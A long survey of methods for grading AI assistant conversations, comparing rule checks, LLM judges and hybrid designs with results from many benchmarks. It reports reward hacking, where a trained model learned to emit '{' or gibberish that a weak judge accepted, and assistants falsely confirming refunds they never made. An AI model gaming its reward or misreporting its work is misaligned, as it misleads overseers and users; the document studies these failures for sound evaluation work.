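| Rechecking | A judge reviews only what the rule rejects | A program fails a recipe that mentions tahini, and a judge passes it because the text says "instead of tahini" | pass = *R* + (1 − *R*) × *J* |

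Each *v* is the verdict on one requirement, *g* is the gate and *R* is the rule. Each is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. *J* is the judge's score, and *f* is a fixed program. Many evaluations use more than one of these designs.

### Routing in ComplexIF

*ComplexIF* uses routing to score conversations of up to ten user turns. The user or the system prompt states requirements at different points, and all of them stay in force until the end. The benchmark supplies the earlier replies, so the model under test writes only the last one. As in τ²-bench, the results of the checks are multiplied, so that reply passes only if it meets every requirement.

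The benchmark has two parts. The programmatic split has 1,245 tasks, each with one to three format constraints that a program checks. The rubric split has 1,471 tasks with 10,003 yes-or-no items, an average of 6.8 per task. Programs called detectors decide 2,044 of these items, such as whether a reply contains an emoji, and a judge decides the other 7,959.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled the items in an older set of human-written rubrics as checkable by a program or not. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote new tasks with the same mix of types. An item labeled as checkable went to a detector if a suitable one existed, and all other items went to the judge.

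In one rubric task, the system prompt describes a social media strategist who knows trends only up to early 2023 and should admit this when asked about later events. In turn 5, the user asks which hashtags are popular "right now in June 2024". Gemini 3.1 Pro answered as if its information were current. The detector found the required emoji and the judge passed four other items, but the reply failed the task because it didn't admit the limit, a requirement that no simple program could have checked.

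In a task from the programmatic split, each sentence of a poem had to begin with the last word of the one before. Claude Opus 4.6 ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light", so the program rejected the poem. An LLM judge might have missed the mismatch or accepted it.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on the programmatic split, meeting every constraint in 48.4% of the tasks. The 14 models averaged 25.1%. The tasks are hard, but the researchers kept only those that a strong model had solved at least once in eight attempts. The stored solutions to three of them no longer pass after an update to the checkers. The comparison between models is not entirely fair, since most of the open models ran with thinking turned off. Turning it on raised Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6%, above Claude Opus 4.6's 31.5%.

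Meeting several constraints at once was much harder for the models than remembering them. On average, they passed 33.4% of the tasks with one constraint, 20.5% of those with two and 12.5% of those with three, although the share of individual constraints they met stayed between 33% and 40%. Varying the conversation length from four to ten turns had no detectable effect, and the models met early constraints about as often as recent ones.

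Claude Opus 4.6 led on the rubric split, with an average of 76.5% across three judges. The judges graded identical replies, so any difference between their scores comes from the judges. The table shows the percentage of tasks passed.

| Graded model | Judge: Claude Opus 4.6 | Judge: GPT-5.5 | Judge: GPT-OSS 120B | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0 | 73.3 | 74.2 | 8.7 |
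| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0 | 71.7 | 71.0 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.8 | 68.1 | 69.5 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 55.3 | 48.0 | 55.5 | 7.5 |

Changing the judge shifted a model's score by 5 to 9 points, but the judges ranked the 14 models almost identically (Spearman correlation of at least 0.97). They agreed less on individual items. Any two judges gave the same verdict on 93 to 95% of the items they graded, but each judge passes about 90% of items, so they would have agreed on about 85% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.53 to 0.64. The researchers suggest that these disagreements average out over thousands of items, which would explain why the ranking is stable.

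The ranking is less certain at the top. As a judge, Claude Opus 4.6 scored itself 5.2 points ahead of the next model, while GPT-5.5 scored it only 1.6 points ahead. Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the tasks and rubrics, which may have given it an advantage under every judge.

The judges also graded all of a task's items in one call. Peng and colleagues found that judges of long coding sessions were less accurate when a prompt contained four or five items, so separate calls might have given more reliable verdicts.

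### Graders that can abstain

Routing can also save money. *SAGE* (Khoury, Lin and Mishra, 2026) sends each requirement to the cheapest grader that can decide it, and a grader that is uncertain can abstain and pass the requirement on. The method is for dialogues such as train bookings, where the assistant records details like the destination as the user supplies them.

After each turn, a program compares the record with its previous version and generates yes-or-no questions about possible faults. Fixed rules answer some of these, such as whether the assistant confirmed the booking while a required field was empty. A small model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, answers others, such as whether the conversation supports the destination in the record. It abstains if its probabilities for "supported" and "contradicted" are less than 0.20 apart. A large language model can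 be added as a last step, but 81 to 91% of the questions did not need a paid model.

A turn fails if any grader finds a fault, passes if the graders answer every question without finding one, and is otherwise undecided. Khoury and colleagues count undecided turns as acceptable in their main results, so a turn may pass without a full check when every grader abstains.

The SAGE paper tests the method on planted faults using the F1 score, which is high only if a grader finds most of the faults and raises few false alarms. Without its optional last step, SAGE scored between 0.864 and 0.929 on four sets of dialogues, while the best GPT-4.1 judge for each set scored between 0.789 and 0.923. But for three of the four types of fault, the program that planted the fault used the same condition as the rule that detects it.

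The result changed when people supplied the labels. On 194 turns that two annotators had labeled identically, SAGE scored 0.825 and the best judge 0.904. Almost all of this gap came from one type of fault, where the user gives a detail and the assistant doesn't record it. The annotators called this a failure in only 1 of 30 cases, either because they overlooked the missing detail or didn't mind it. Without these cases, the scores were 0.909 and 0.920. SAGE's clearest advantage is therefore its price. It needs no paid calls, while a GPT-4.1 judge that rated each turn several times cost $4.70 to $8.00 per 1,000 turns.

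### How errors build up

Suppose a reply must pass every item, and a judge wrongly rejects 5% of the items that a reply meets. If the judge's errors are independent, a reply that meets all seven of its items (about the average number in ComplexIF's rubric split) passes only 0.95⁷ ≈ 70% of the time.

| Items that must all pass | Perfect reply passes, judge wrongly rejects 5% | Perfect reply passes, judge wrongly rejects 1% |
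|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 3 | 86% | 97% |
| 7 | 70% | 93% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |

To pass 95% of perfect replies with seven items, the judge could wrongly reject at most 0.7% of items.

Requiring every item to pass makes false passes rarer. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 5% of the items a reply meets and wrongly accepts 20% of the items it misses. A reply that misses one of seven items passes only if the judge accepts that item and the six others, which happens 0.20 × 0.95⁶ = 15% of the time. A reply that misses two items passes 3% of the time. An all-must-pass score from an imperfect judge is therefore likely to make a good assistant look worse than it is.

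Checking some items with a program helps if the program is correct. If exact checks decide two of the seven items, the judge can err on only five, and a perfect reply passes 77% of the time.

However, the judge's errors may not be independent. If a judge tends to be wrong about several items in the same reply, fewer perfect replies fail, so the pass rate would be between 70% and 95%. *ComplexIF* tested whether the models' own failures were independent. If they were, a model that meets a share *q* of single constraints would pass a task with *k* constraints about *q*ᵏ of the time. The models passed more often than this, by about 3 points with two constraints and 6 points with three, because failures were concentrated in hard tasks. Judges' errors might also be concentrated in hard replies, but *ComplexIF* didn't test this.

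### Averages and gates can reverse a ranking

An evaluator can give partial credit to keep one small mistake from deciding the verdict, but which reply wins can then depend on the formula used to combine the scores. Here are two invented replies, each graded on three rules and five rubric items.

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules passed | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Rubric items met | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
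| Average of the two shares | (1.00 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.80 | (0.67 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.83 |
| Rules as a gate, then the rubric share | 1 × 0.60 = 0.60 | 0 × 1.00 = 0 |
| Everything must pass | 0 | 0 |

B wins on average, A wins with a gate, and the all-must-pass formula can't separate them.

Weights can reverse the order too. *KnowU-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants that operate mobile phones, combines a rule score and a judge score with the formula

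score = λ × rule score + (1 − λ) × judge score

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that can differ between tasks. The average in the table uses λ = 0.5. In this example B wins if λ is below about 0.55, and A wins if it is above that.

The choice should depend on which failures are unacceptable. Suppose the replies handle the tahini refund, and the rules check that the database shows the right refund, that the reply states the amount, and that it is under 80 words. A score of 0.83 is far too generous if B refunded the whole order, but zero is too harsh if B's only mistake was using 84 words. The evaluator could make the refund check a gate, so that a wrong refund scores zero, and give partial credit for the other checks.

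Ye and colleagues chose the gates in Hy-MultiTurn on this principle. In one conversation, a user at a pharmaceutical company lists the formal conditions for quarantining a batch. Later the user reports weaker warning signs and asks for a quarantine plan. None of the conditions has been met, so a reply that provides the plan fails the gate, even if the details are accurate. The benchmark has no gate for tasks with dozens of formatting rules, because a gate would score one broken rule the same as twenty.

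*Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue* (2026), which scores how human a chat seems, also grades faults by severity. Its program searches for faults such as exact repetition or a claim to be in the same place as the user. Fatal faults set the score to zero, while less serious ones are only recorded.

### Gates that are weak or rarely used

An evaluation can report rule failures to its judges instead of setting the score to zero. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) adds any serious rule failure, such as the assistant never calling a required tool, to the text its judges read. The judges can then consider whether the failure mattered, but they can also give it too little weight.

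A gate may also have almost no effect. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tests assistants in conversations with an initial request and two follow-ups, and scores each request separately. If the software tools returned only descriptions of themselves and no data, the gate fails the request without consulting the judge. This happened in 20 of 70,740 requests, or 0.03%. The judge decided all the others, so the scores are only as reliable as the judge. Evaluations that mix rules and judges should report how many verdicts came from each, as *ToolTurns* does.

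### Extracting claims from a conversation

In extraction, a language model picks out facts, and a program decides whether the reply passes by applying fixed rules to them. A person can therefore see exactly why a reply failed.

SKG-Eval, the dialogue-scoring method by Shil and Samui, uses extraction to find contradictions between turns:

1. A language model converts each reply into short claims with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "skipping breakfast – slows – metabolism".
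2. A program adds the claims to a graph, a network that links everything the assistant has stated so far. It merges subjects that have nearly the same meaning.
3. The program compares new claims with old ones about the same thing. It looks for a negation, a pair of opposites such as "increases" and "decreases", a changed number, and vaguer conflicts in meaning. Each kind of conflict has a confidence value.
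4. The logic score is 1 minus the highest confidence found. The program averages it with scores for relevance and for consistency with the history, using one of three sets of weights chosen by the length of the reply and of the user's message.
5. If the logic score is below 0.60, the program caps the reply's total at 0.40. The pass mark is 0.60.

If the user asks for a change, such as a new advertising slogan, the program ignores the old claim, so the assistant isn't penalized for doing what the user asked.

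In Shil and Samui's example, the assistant states in turn 1 that skipping breakfast slows metabolism and in turn 4 that it has no effect on metabolic rate. The program detects the negation with a confidence of 0.95, so the logic score is 0.05. The reply is relevant (0.80) and connected to the earlier discussion (1.00), which gives

0.5 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 1.00 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.615

The average alone would therefore have passed a direct contradiction. The cap lowers the score to 0.40, and the reply fails.

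The same example shows a problem with the thresholds. In turn 3, the assistant says that carbohydrates are the preferred fuel source. This contradicts nothing, but the program flags a vague conflict, and the logic score is 0.55. Shil and Samui treat the reply as a pass, although the cap in their own rule should make it fail. Even the mildest type of conflict lowers the logic score to 0.55 or less, so the cap would apply whenever the program flags any conflict.

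SKG-Eval's scores for single replies correlated with human ratings at 0.74 on both MT-Bench and *MultiChallenge*. GPT-4o, which also read the conversation history, reached 0.69 and 0.66. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a newer judge might do better. SKG-Eval had a larger lead at detecting specific kinds of contradiction (an F1 score of 79.8% against 60.4%), but that test had only six conversations, and Shil and Samui designed them around the conflicts their program looks for.

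The contradiction check would probably miss the hummus recipe, because "A guest is allergic to sesame" and "hummus contains tahini" share no subject or object and don't contradict each other. The program would need another rule to connect them.

### Extracting evidence for a checklist

*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies extraction to the last reply in a conversation with a simulated user. In one conversation, the user wants a simple spreadsheet to track inventory, then gradually adds barcode scanning, synchronization between several locations and demand forecasting. Finally, the user asks for a timeline to build it all within a couple of months. A good reply has to make clear that the project is now far too big for that and reject the timeline.

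Each of the 490 scenarios lists things the reply must contain and things it must not. A language model checks the reply for evidence of each, and code combines the findings using the scenario's rule. One reply acknowledged how complex the project had become but still gave a plan lasting a few months, so it failed. A judge giving an overall grade might have rewarded the acknowledgment and overlooked the plan.

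The code always gives the same verdict for the same evidence, but the evidence depends on the model that extracts it. When Chen and colleagues used different models to extract evidence from the same replies, each pair of models led to the same verdict in 92 to 96% of cases. The verdicts based on each model's evidence matched human judgments in 88 to 90% of the cases checked. The pass criteria can also be wrong. Human reviewers found them valid in 89 of 100 scenarios.

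### Neuro-symbolic verification

Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, combine extraction with routing. "Neuro-symbolic" means that the method uses both a neural network, here a language model, and formal logic. The method is called NSVIF, and it doesn't need a person to write the requirements down first. A language model enters the decision in four places:

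1. It extracts the constraints from the instruction and writes a logical formula that connects them.
2. It sorts the constraints into those that code can check and those that require understanding the text.
3. It writes a short program for each constraint that code can check.
4. It judges the remaining constraints, such as whether the tone is positive.

Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, then combines the verdicts using a formula that can allow alternatives instead of requiring every check to pass. For example, a request for a friendly invitation that either has under 80 words or uses bullet points becomes "friendly AND (under 80 words OR bullet points)".

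Su and colleagues tested NSVIF on 820 pieces of writing, of which 391 followed their instructions and 429 did not. The table shows the results with GPT-4.1 as the language model.

| Method | Good texts rejected | Bad texts accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge for the whole instruction | 2 | 347 | 69.1% |
| Formula, with a judge for every constraint | 49 | 81 | 84.0% |
| Formula, with code where possible | 18 | 23 | 94.8% |

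The single judge accepted 81% of the bad texts. Splitting the instruction into separate constraints prevented most of these false passes, and using code prevented most of the rest. For example, GPT-4.1 tended to estimate word counts, while a program counts the words.

In all 23 of NSVIF's remaining false passes, GPT-4.1 spoiled an exact check by changing the text while handing it to the checking program, and the altered version met the requirements. The evaluator could prevent this by having the program read the original text directly. Of the 18 false fails, 12 came from constraints that GPT-4.1 judged itself. In four others, it couldn't write a working program, so it judged the constraint instead and got it wrong. One came from a constraint it had invented, and one from another altered text.

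The method also needs a capable model. With the small GPT-4o-mini, the method's F1 score was 37.3%, compared with 66.6% when the same model was used as a single judge. GPT-4o-mini put at least one constraint in the wrong category in 508 of the 820 instructions. In one case, it checked whether a text was about education by searching for the word "education". All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably make fewer such mistakes.

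The test used single writing instructions, so it doesn't show how well a model would extract constraints from a conversation, where users can change or withdraw them.

### Rechecking what a rule rejects

Rechecking is meant for rules that are too narrow. *MM-tau-p²* (2026) describes one in τ²-bench that compares the assistant's tool calls with a prescribed list. An assistant can fail for entering a different expression into a calculator, even if the result is the same. The paper instead gives an LLM judge the prescribed and actual calls and has it decide which calls were necessary and whether the assistant made them. This avoids some false fails, but the judge then decides the easy cases as well.

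*VAKRA* (2026), which tests assistants that gather information from software tools and documents, uses the judge more sparingly. A program first checks whether the assistant retrieved all the information in the reference solution. The judge reviews only inconclusive cases, such as partial matches or differences in format. A judge then grades the final answer only if the assistant passes this stage.

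Gating and rechecking have opposite effects on errors. Suppose a rule and a judge can grade the same requirement. The rule rejects 20% of good replies and accepts 1% of bad ones, while the judge rejects 5% of good replies and accepts 10% of bad ones. If their errors are independent, the results are as follows.

| Method | Good replies rejected | Bad replies accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 20% | 1% |
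| Judge alone | 5% | 10% |
| Gating: both must accept | 1 − 0.80 × 0.95 = 24% | 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.1% |
| Rechecking: the judge reviews rejections | 0.20 × 0.05 = 1% | 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10 = 10.9% |

Rechecking nearly eliminates false fails but accepts slightly more bad replies than the judge alone. It is a reasonable choice for the mathematics answers that Xu and colleagues studied, where the rule rejected many correct answers. It can't correct a rule that is too loose, because the judge only rechecks replies that the rule rejects. For example, the hummus recipe would pass a search for the word "sesame" and never reach the judge.

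The real improvement may be smaller than the table shows, because both the rule and the judge can misjudge a reply in an unusual form. Rechecking still saves judge calls. If 900 of 1,000 replies are good, the judge reads only the 279 that the rule rejected, of which 180 are good and 99 are bad.

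## Is the combination more reliable than either part alone?

An evaluator could test this by grading a few hundred ordinary conversations with rules alone, with a judge alone and with both. Human reviewers would decide which conversations were acceptable. They would see the full record, including the assistant's tool calls, but none of the three verdicts. The evaluator could then count each method's false passes and false fails.

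No published study seems to do all of this. Partial comparisons mostly favor the combination, because rules and judges tend to fail on different requirements. However, the benefit depends on how good the judge is and how the evaluator combines the two.

Five studies each cover part of the comparison. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) graded records of assistants doing office tasks. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) worked with single replies, and *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) worked with mathematics answers. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) and *ToolTurns* (Gholami and colleagues) graded conversations.

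| Study | Rules alone | Judge alone | Both | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | The rules' own findings, with people reviewing the disagreements |
| Peng and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | An existing benchmark's labels |
| Huang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | GPT-4o's labels, which people checked on a sample |
| Bodhwani and colleagues | Only as the standard | Yes | No | A mostly rule-based check |
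| Gholami and colleagues | No | Yes | Barely | Human labels |

*ComplexIF* uses both a judge and rule-based checks but doesn't test whether the combination works better than a judge alone. Subasic and colleagues don't make this comparison either, because their combined metric adds measures of similarity to a human reply rather than pass-or-fail rules.

### What rules add to a judge

In one *Claw-Eval* task, an email asks the assistant to notify "Manager Zhang" about a budget review, but the contact list contains three people named Zhang. The assistant should ask which one before messaging any of them. If its tool calls or the service's log show that it messaged one first, a rule sets the whole score to zero. Nine of 14 models scored zero on all three attempts.

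The researchers tested whether a judge could replace such rules. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the transcript, every tool call and the grading program's source code. It missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the rules had found (44%) and 15 of 118 failures to recover from tool errors (13%). When they added the services' complete logs, it missed the same 12 violations and one more recovery failure, and it raised false alarms on 2 of 50 clean cases. The judge had both the rules and the evidence, but didn't reliably apply the rules to the evidence. Across all 14 models, it missed 37 of 96 safety violations (39%).

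These percentages count only the violations that the rules found, so the rules could not do worse than the LLM judge. To address this, two people reviewed the 27 disputed cases (12 on safety and 15 on tool errors) without knowing which method had flagged them. They agreed with the rules in all 12 safety cases and 13 of the 15 tool-error cases. They also reviewed 50 cases that both methods had passed and judged that 2 should have failed. Most cases pass both methods, so even a low rate of shared misses could add up to many undetected problems.

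This is good evidence for using a rule wherever one fits, although Gemini 3 Flash is not Google's strongest model and a better judge might miss less. It is weaker evidence about conversations, because the number of records matches the benchmark's 161 office tasks, which suggests that the records don't include its 38 dialogues with a simulated user.

### What a judge adds to rules

*Claw-Eval* has no version with rules alone, so it can't show what the judge contributes. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examined what a judge adds by applying an LLM judge to airline conversations that had already passed the outcome check. The judge flagged 32 of GPT-5's successes for breaking procedure, and the researchers upheld 30 on review. In some, the assistant had offered compensation that the policy didn't allow or misstated the cancellation rules. In others, the assistant never carried out an action the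 user had confirmed.

Rules alone would have counted all 30 as successes. According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), the same method found violations in 27 to 78% of the successes reported on τ-bench. But the reviewers knew the judge had flagged every case they read, and their review measures only false alarms, not the violations the judge missed.

### All three versions, on single replies

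Peng and colleagues developed VerIF for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many replies and a checker rewards the good ones. In VerIF, a program checks length, format and keywords, and an LLM judge checks everything else, such as style. Before any training, the researchers tested the checker on pairs of replies to the same instruction. The table shows how often each version picked the better reply, with the open model QwQ-32B as the judge.

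| Method | Worse reply breaks a constraint that code can check | Worse reply breaks a constraint on style or content | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code alone | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| Judge alone | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Both | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

The low figures probably mean that a tie counts as wrong, since guessing between two replies would be right half the time. For example, a program that measures length gives both replies the same grade if they differ only in style.

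The combination scored about as well on each kind of constraint as the better of its two parts. It sent each constraint to the grader that handles it better, but didn't make individual verdicts more accurate.

Whether code or the judge is more reliable alone depends on the mix of constraints. The figures imply that about three quarters of the pairs depended on a constraint that code can check, but only about 22% of the constraints in VerIF's training data are checkable by code. If the pairs had that mix, code alone would be right on about 24% of them, the judge alone on 44% and both together on 51%. The judge would probably also contribute more than code in ordinary conversation, where most requirements concern content or tone.

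The researchers then trained the same model with each version of the checker and tested it on Multi-IF, a benchmark of three-turn conversations. Third-turn accuracy rose from 40.3% before training to 46.0% with code alone, 51.2% with a judge checking every constraint, and 54.0% with both. This evidence is indirect because the training data had only one turn and the test measures the trained model, not the checker. On another benchmark, CFBench, the model trained with a judge that checked only the constraints assigned to it, ignoring the rest, scored slightly higher than the model trained with the combination (73% against 72%).

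### When rechecking backfires

Huang and colleagues had a judge recheck the answers that a rule had rejected. They used GPT-4o's labels for 8,000 math answers as the reference, and those labels closely matched two people's labels on a sample (kappa 0.93).

For the hardest of four question sets, the table gives errors per 100 right answers, calculated from the published rates. The small judge is a general model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the specialized judge was trained to check answers.

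| Method | False fails | False passes | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 12.3 | 1.1 | 13.4 |
| Small judge alone | 27.9 | 4.0 | 31.9 |
| Rule, then small judge | 9.7 | 4.4 | 14.1 |
| Specialized judge alone | 4.2 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| Rule, then specialized judge | 2.4 | 2.0 | 4.4 |

Combining the rule with the specialized judge produced fewer errors than using either alone. Combining the rule with the small judge produced slightly more errors than the rule alone, because the judge accepted more wrong answers than right ones among those the rule had rejected. On the other three sets, which had easier questions, even the small judge reduced the total number of errors.

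The combination also showed a weakness in training. A model trained with the rule alone averaged 55.0% on six math tests, and one trained with the rule and the small judge averaged 57.3%. Fine-tuning the small judge made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but the model trained with it learned to output a single "{" or a long string of gibberish, which the judge accepted. After about 450 steps, the model's rewards rose sharply while its real accuracy collapsed. Its best result was 55.6%.

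Rechecking created this opening because it lets the judge overturn the rule's correct rejection. With gating, the rule's rejection of the "{" would have stood. A judge that gave its verdict without writing out its reasoning also resisted such tricks. The risk is smaller when an evaluator only measures an assistant, but it grows again if developers keep adjusting the assistant to raise its score.

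Both studies concern checkers for training, and neither tests a judge on conversations. They show how errors combine, but their error rates may not apply to dialogue.

### Satisfied customers whose task failed

Bodhwani and colleagues at Amazon studied a common way to choose between versions of an assistant. Simulated users talk to each version, a judge scores the conversations, and developers deploy the version with the higher score. The researchers ran 25 configurations of models from six companies on τ²-bench's retail and airline tasks, producing about 3,700 conversations. They then compared two kinds of judge with the benchmark's own scoring.

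The satisfaction judge plays an ordinary shopper and rates how the conversation felt from 1 to 7. It sees only the messages between the user and the assistant, not the tool calls or the task description. If the assistant says a refund is on its way, this judge can't check whether the refund was registered or the amount was right. The policy-aware judge sees the whole record and is instructed to prioritize company policy and solving the task.

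On airline tasks, the satisfaction judge gave 523 conversations at least 5 out of 7, but 325 of these (62.1%) had failed the deterministic check of the database and the required facts. On retail tasks, 24.1% of the conversations rated this highly had failed. The paper doesn't report how many airline conversations failed overall, so we can't tell whether highly rated ones failed more or less often than the rest. Some of the 325 were probably failed by mistake, since audits have found wrong targets in τ²-bench.

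Across both domains combined, 40.2% of the conversations failed. The failure rate was 32.7% among those that the satisfaction judge rated highly and 20.0% among those that the policy-aware judge rated highly.

The retail standard combines rule-based checks with a language model that checks statements about the conversation. The language model's check could change the outcome only when the database check had passed, and it did so in only 113 of the 2,537 conversations where it applied (4.5%). The paper doesn't report whether those changes were correct.

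### People were no better at spotting failure

Three people also rated 150 conversations, seeing only the messages. The published totals give this breakdown:

| Average human rating | Task succeeded | Task failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more out of 7 | 17 | 23 | 42.5% |
| Below 5 | 47 | 63 | 42.7% |

People's satisfaction with a conversation therefore gave no information about whether the task had succeeded. The raters agreed well with each other, and their instructions were to rate the experience of being served rather than the result, so this doesn't mean they were careless.

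The sample may exaggerate the problem because the researchers deliberately impaired four of its 12 versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, using settings such as tight length limits. One impaired version stopped after six steps and never completed a task, but people rated it 4.64 on average, higher than seven of the eight working versions. Each of its messages was helpful, and the conversation ended before anything could visibly go wrong. These averages are rough, since each version had only about a dozen rated conversations.

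Seeing the whole record didn't always help either. In one retail conversation, a customer wanted every pending T-shirt order changed to a purple V-neck in size S. The assistant reported making both changes, but it had missed an order. Both judges gave the conversation 7 out of 7, and people gave it 5.5. Only the benchmark's check counted it as a failure.

Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that a judge's reliability depends on the evidence it is given, not on how capable it is. But their two judges differed in both evidence and instructions, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. In *Claw-Eval*, extra evidence alone made no difference.

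### Which part is better depends on the failures

GAUGE also includes a rule that checks only whether a conversation reached its normal end. On the 12 crippled versions of Sonnet, the rule's ranking matched the benchmark's slightly better than the policy-aware judge's did (a correlation of 0.87 against 0.80). On the 25 ordinary configurations, the rule's correlation fell to 0.51, while the judge's reached 0.94. The crippled versions failed by breaking off early, which the rule detects, but 96.5% of the failed conversations in the ordinary configurations ended normally.

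Even at 0.94, serious mistakes are still possible. When two configurations differed by less than 10 points in success rate, the judge preferred the worse one 31% of the time. Averaging four judges gave the same 31%, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Developers often have to choose between versions this close, and for those choices checking the results is more useful than adding another judge.

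### Two questions for the same judge

*ToolTurns* shows a similar gap between quality and success without relying on rules. Gholami and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B score nine assistants on both. The quality score was a weighted average of the model's ratings for consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability. For success, the model judged whether the assistant had fully met each of the user's requests.

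The quality and success rankings had a correlation of only 0.23. GPT-5.4-mini ranked first on quality but eighth on success, resolving 56.3% of requests, while GLM-5.2 ranked seventh on quality but second on success, resolving 67.9%. GPT-5.4-mini made the fewest tool calls of any assistant, which helped its efficiency score even when it hadn't found what the user wanted.

Much of the gap comes from efficiency. Without it, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.52. The judge's ratings for correctness alone correlate at about 0.60 with its verdicts on success. All these correlations are imprecise because they are based on only nine assistants.

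The result shows that scoring conversations on quality and scoring them on whether they solved the problem can produce different winners. It doesn't show that rules work better than judges, because a judge produced both sets of scores and the rule decided almost none of the success verdicts. Success also seems easier to grade consistently than quality. The judge agreed with people more on success (kappa 0.68) than on quality (weighted kappa 0.53), although these two versions of kappa aren't directly comparable.

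### A standard made of rules

GAUGE defines success by a database check, so a grader that uses the same check is right by construction, and a judge that disagrees with it is always counted as wrong. The human panel doesn't solve this, because it rated the experience rather than success. Bodhwani and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence on whether people would agree with the check. The blind review in *Claw-Eval* addresses this better, but it covers only 27 disputed cases.

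The objection also has a more practical side, since users care about more than the final state of a database. In an invented example, three assistants handle the tahini refund. The combined score is the average of the database result (1 or 0) and the satisfaction rating divided by 7.

| What the assistant does | Database check | Satisfaction | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the refund and replies only "Done" | Pass | 3 of 7 | 0.71 |
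| Explains politely that it can't make the refund, and who can | Fail | 5 of 7 | 0.36 |
| Warmly confirms a refund that it never made | Fail | 6 of 7 | 0.43 |

The second and third assistants get the same low score on the database check, although the second customer knows what to do next and the third will wait for money that isn't coming. Both assistants get higher satisfaction ratings than the one that made the refund. The third assistant's false confirmation also gets a higher combined score than the second's honest explanation.

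Bodhwani and colleagues recommend assessing satisfaction and task completion separately. This answers much of the objection, because evaluators can then see that a curt assistant succeeded or a polite one failed, whatever its satisfaction rating. Someone still has to decide how much each measure matters. A company could, for example, require a minimum success rate and choose the assistant with the highest satisfaction among those that meet it.

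Separate scores still don't distinguish the honest failure from the false confirmation. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* puts false confirmations in their own category, false success, in which the assistant claims to have completed a task but the check shows it did not. Detecting false success in the refund example takes both a language model to recognize that the assistant claimed to have made the refund and a program to find that the database contains no refund.

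## How can the final scores be validated and corrected?

Suppose a judge passes 700 of an assistant's 1,000 conversations. Before reporting a 70% pass rate, the evaluator should have people label some of those conversations to find out how often the judge is wrong. The evaluator can then use the same labels to correct the 70% and estimate how uncertain it is.

### Label, freeze, test once

The order of the steps matters:

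1. Draw a random sample of the conversations. Have several people label each one from the full record, without seeing the judge's verdict.
2. Split the sample in two. Revise the judge's prompt on one part until its errors are acceptable.
3. Freeze the prompt and the version of the judge model, run the judge once on the other part, and report that result.
4. Count false passes and false fails separately for each type of requirement.

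If an evaluator revises a judge prompt after reading 100 conversations, the prompt will fit those 100 better than new ones. If the evaluator revises it again after seeing its results on held-out conversations, those conversations become development data, and the next test needs newly labeled conversations. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, points out that systems built on LLM judges rarely keep development and held-out data separate.

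*MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) did keep them separate. In this benchmark, a language model plays a doctor, questions a simulated patient for up to 20 turns and states a diagnosis. GPT-4o then judges whether that diagnosis matches the known one. The judge's prompt needs rules for inexact matches. "Nephrolithiasis" counts as "kidney stone", but "infection" is too vague for bacterial meningitis, and an answer that doesn't choose between appendicitis and gastroenteritis fails.

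Three resident physicians independently labeled 300 dialogues, and the majority label counted as correct. The researchers finalized the prompt using 100 of the dialogues, then tested it unchanged on the other 200. GPT-4o matched the majority label on about 88 to 90% of those 200 (kappa about 0.70 to 0.80).

With 200 dialogues, the 89% accuracy has a margin of error of about 4 points. The best of the 15 models diagnosed only 42% of cases correctly, so a judge that rejected nearly every diagnosis could still seem accurate, but the kappa rules that out. Neither figure shows whether the remaining errors are mostly false passes, which would make the models' true scores lower than the published ones, or false fails, which would make them higher.

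### Conversations with known faults

People can label fewer conversations if a model writes good and bad replies on request. *SIT-Eval* (Mussabayev, Zavertyaev and colleagues, 2026), which tests math tutors against 12 rules, used this approach. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 500 conversations, playing both student and tutor, with instructions to break the rules in half of the tutor's replies. Three experts checked 100 of them and found problems with 0.85% of the items.

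The judge, also Sonnet 4.5, was right on 2,655 of 3,145 verdicts, or 84.4%. The paper also mentions an overall accuracy of 92.6%, which doesn't match these counts. The table shows the three rules the judge scored most accurately and the three it scored least accurately.

| Rule for the tutor | Verdicts | Judge correct |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to the student's emotions | 78 | 100% |
| Don't get distracted | 79 | 99% |
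| Recognize a wrong answer as wrong | 46 | 96% |
| Reveal information in small portions | 381 | 79% |
| Don't give away the solution | 666 | 77% |
| Explain and adapt | 155 | 72% |

The overall figure depends on the mix of rules, so the same judge would look better on a test with more items about emotions. The judge is also much less reliable when assessing a tutor that explains badly than one that goes off topic.

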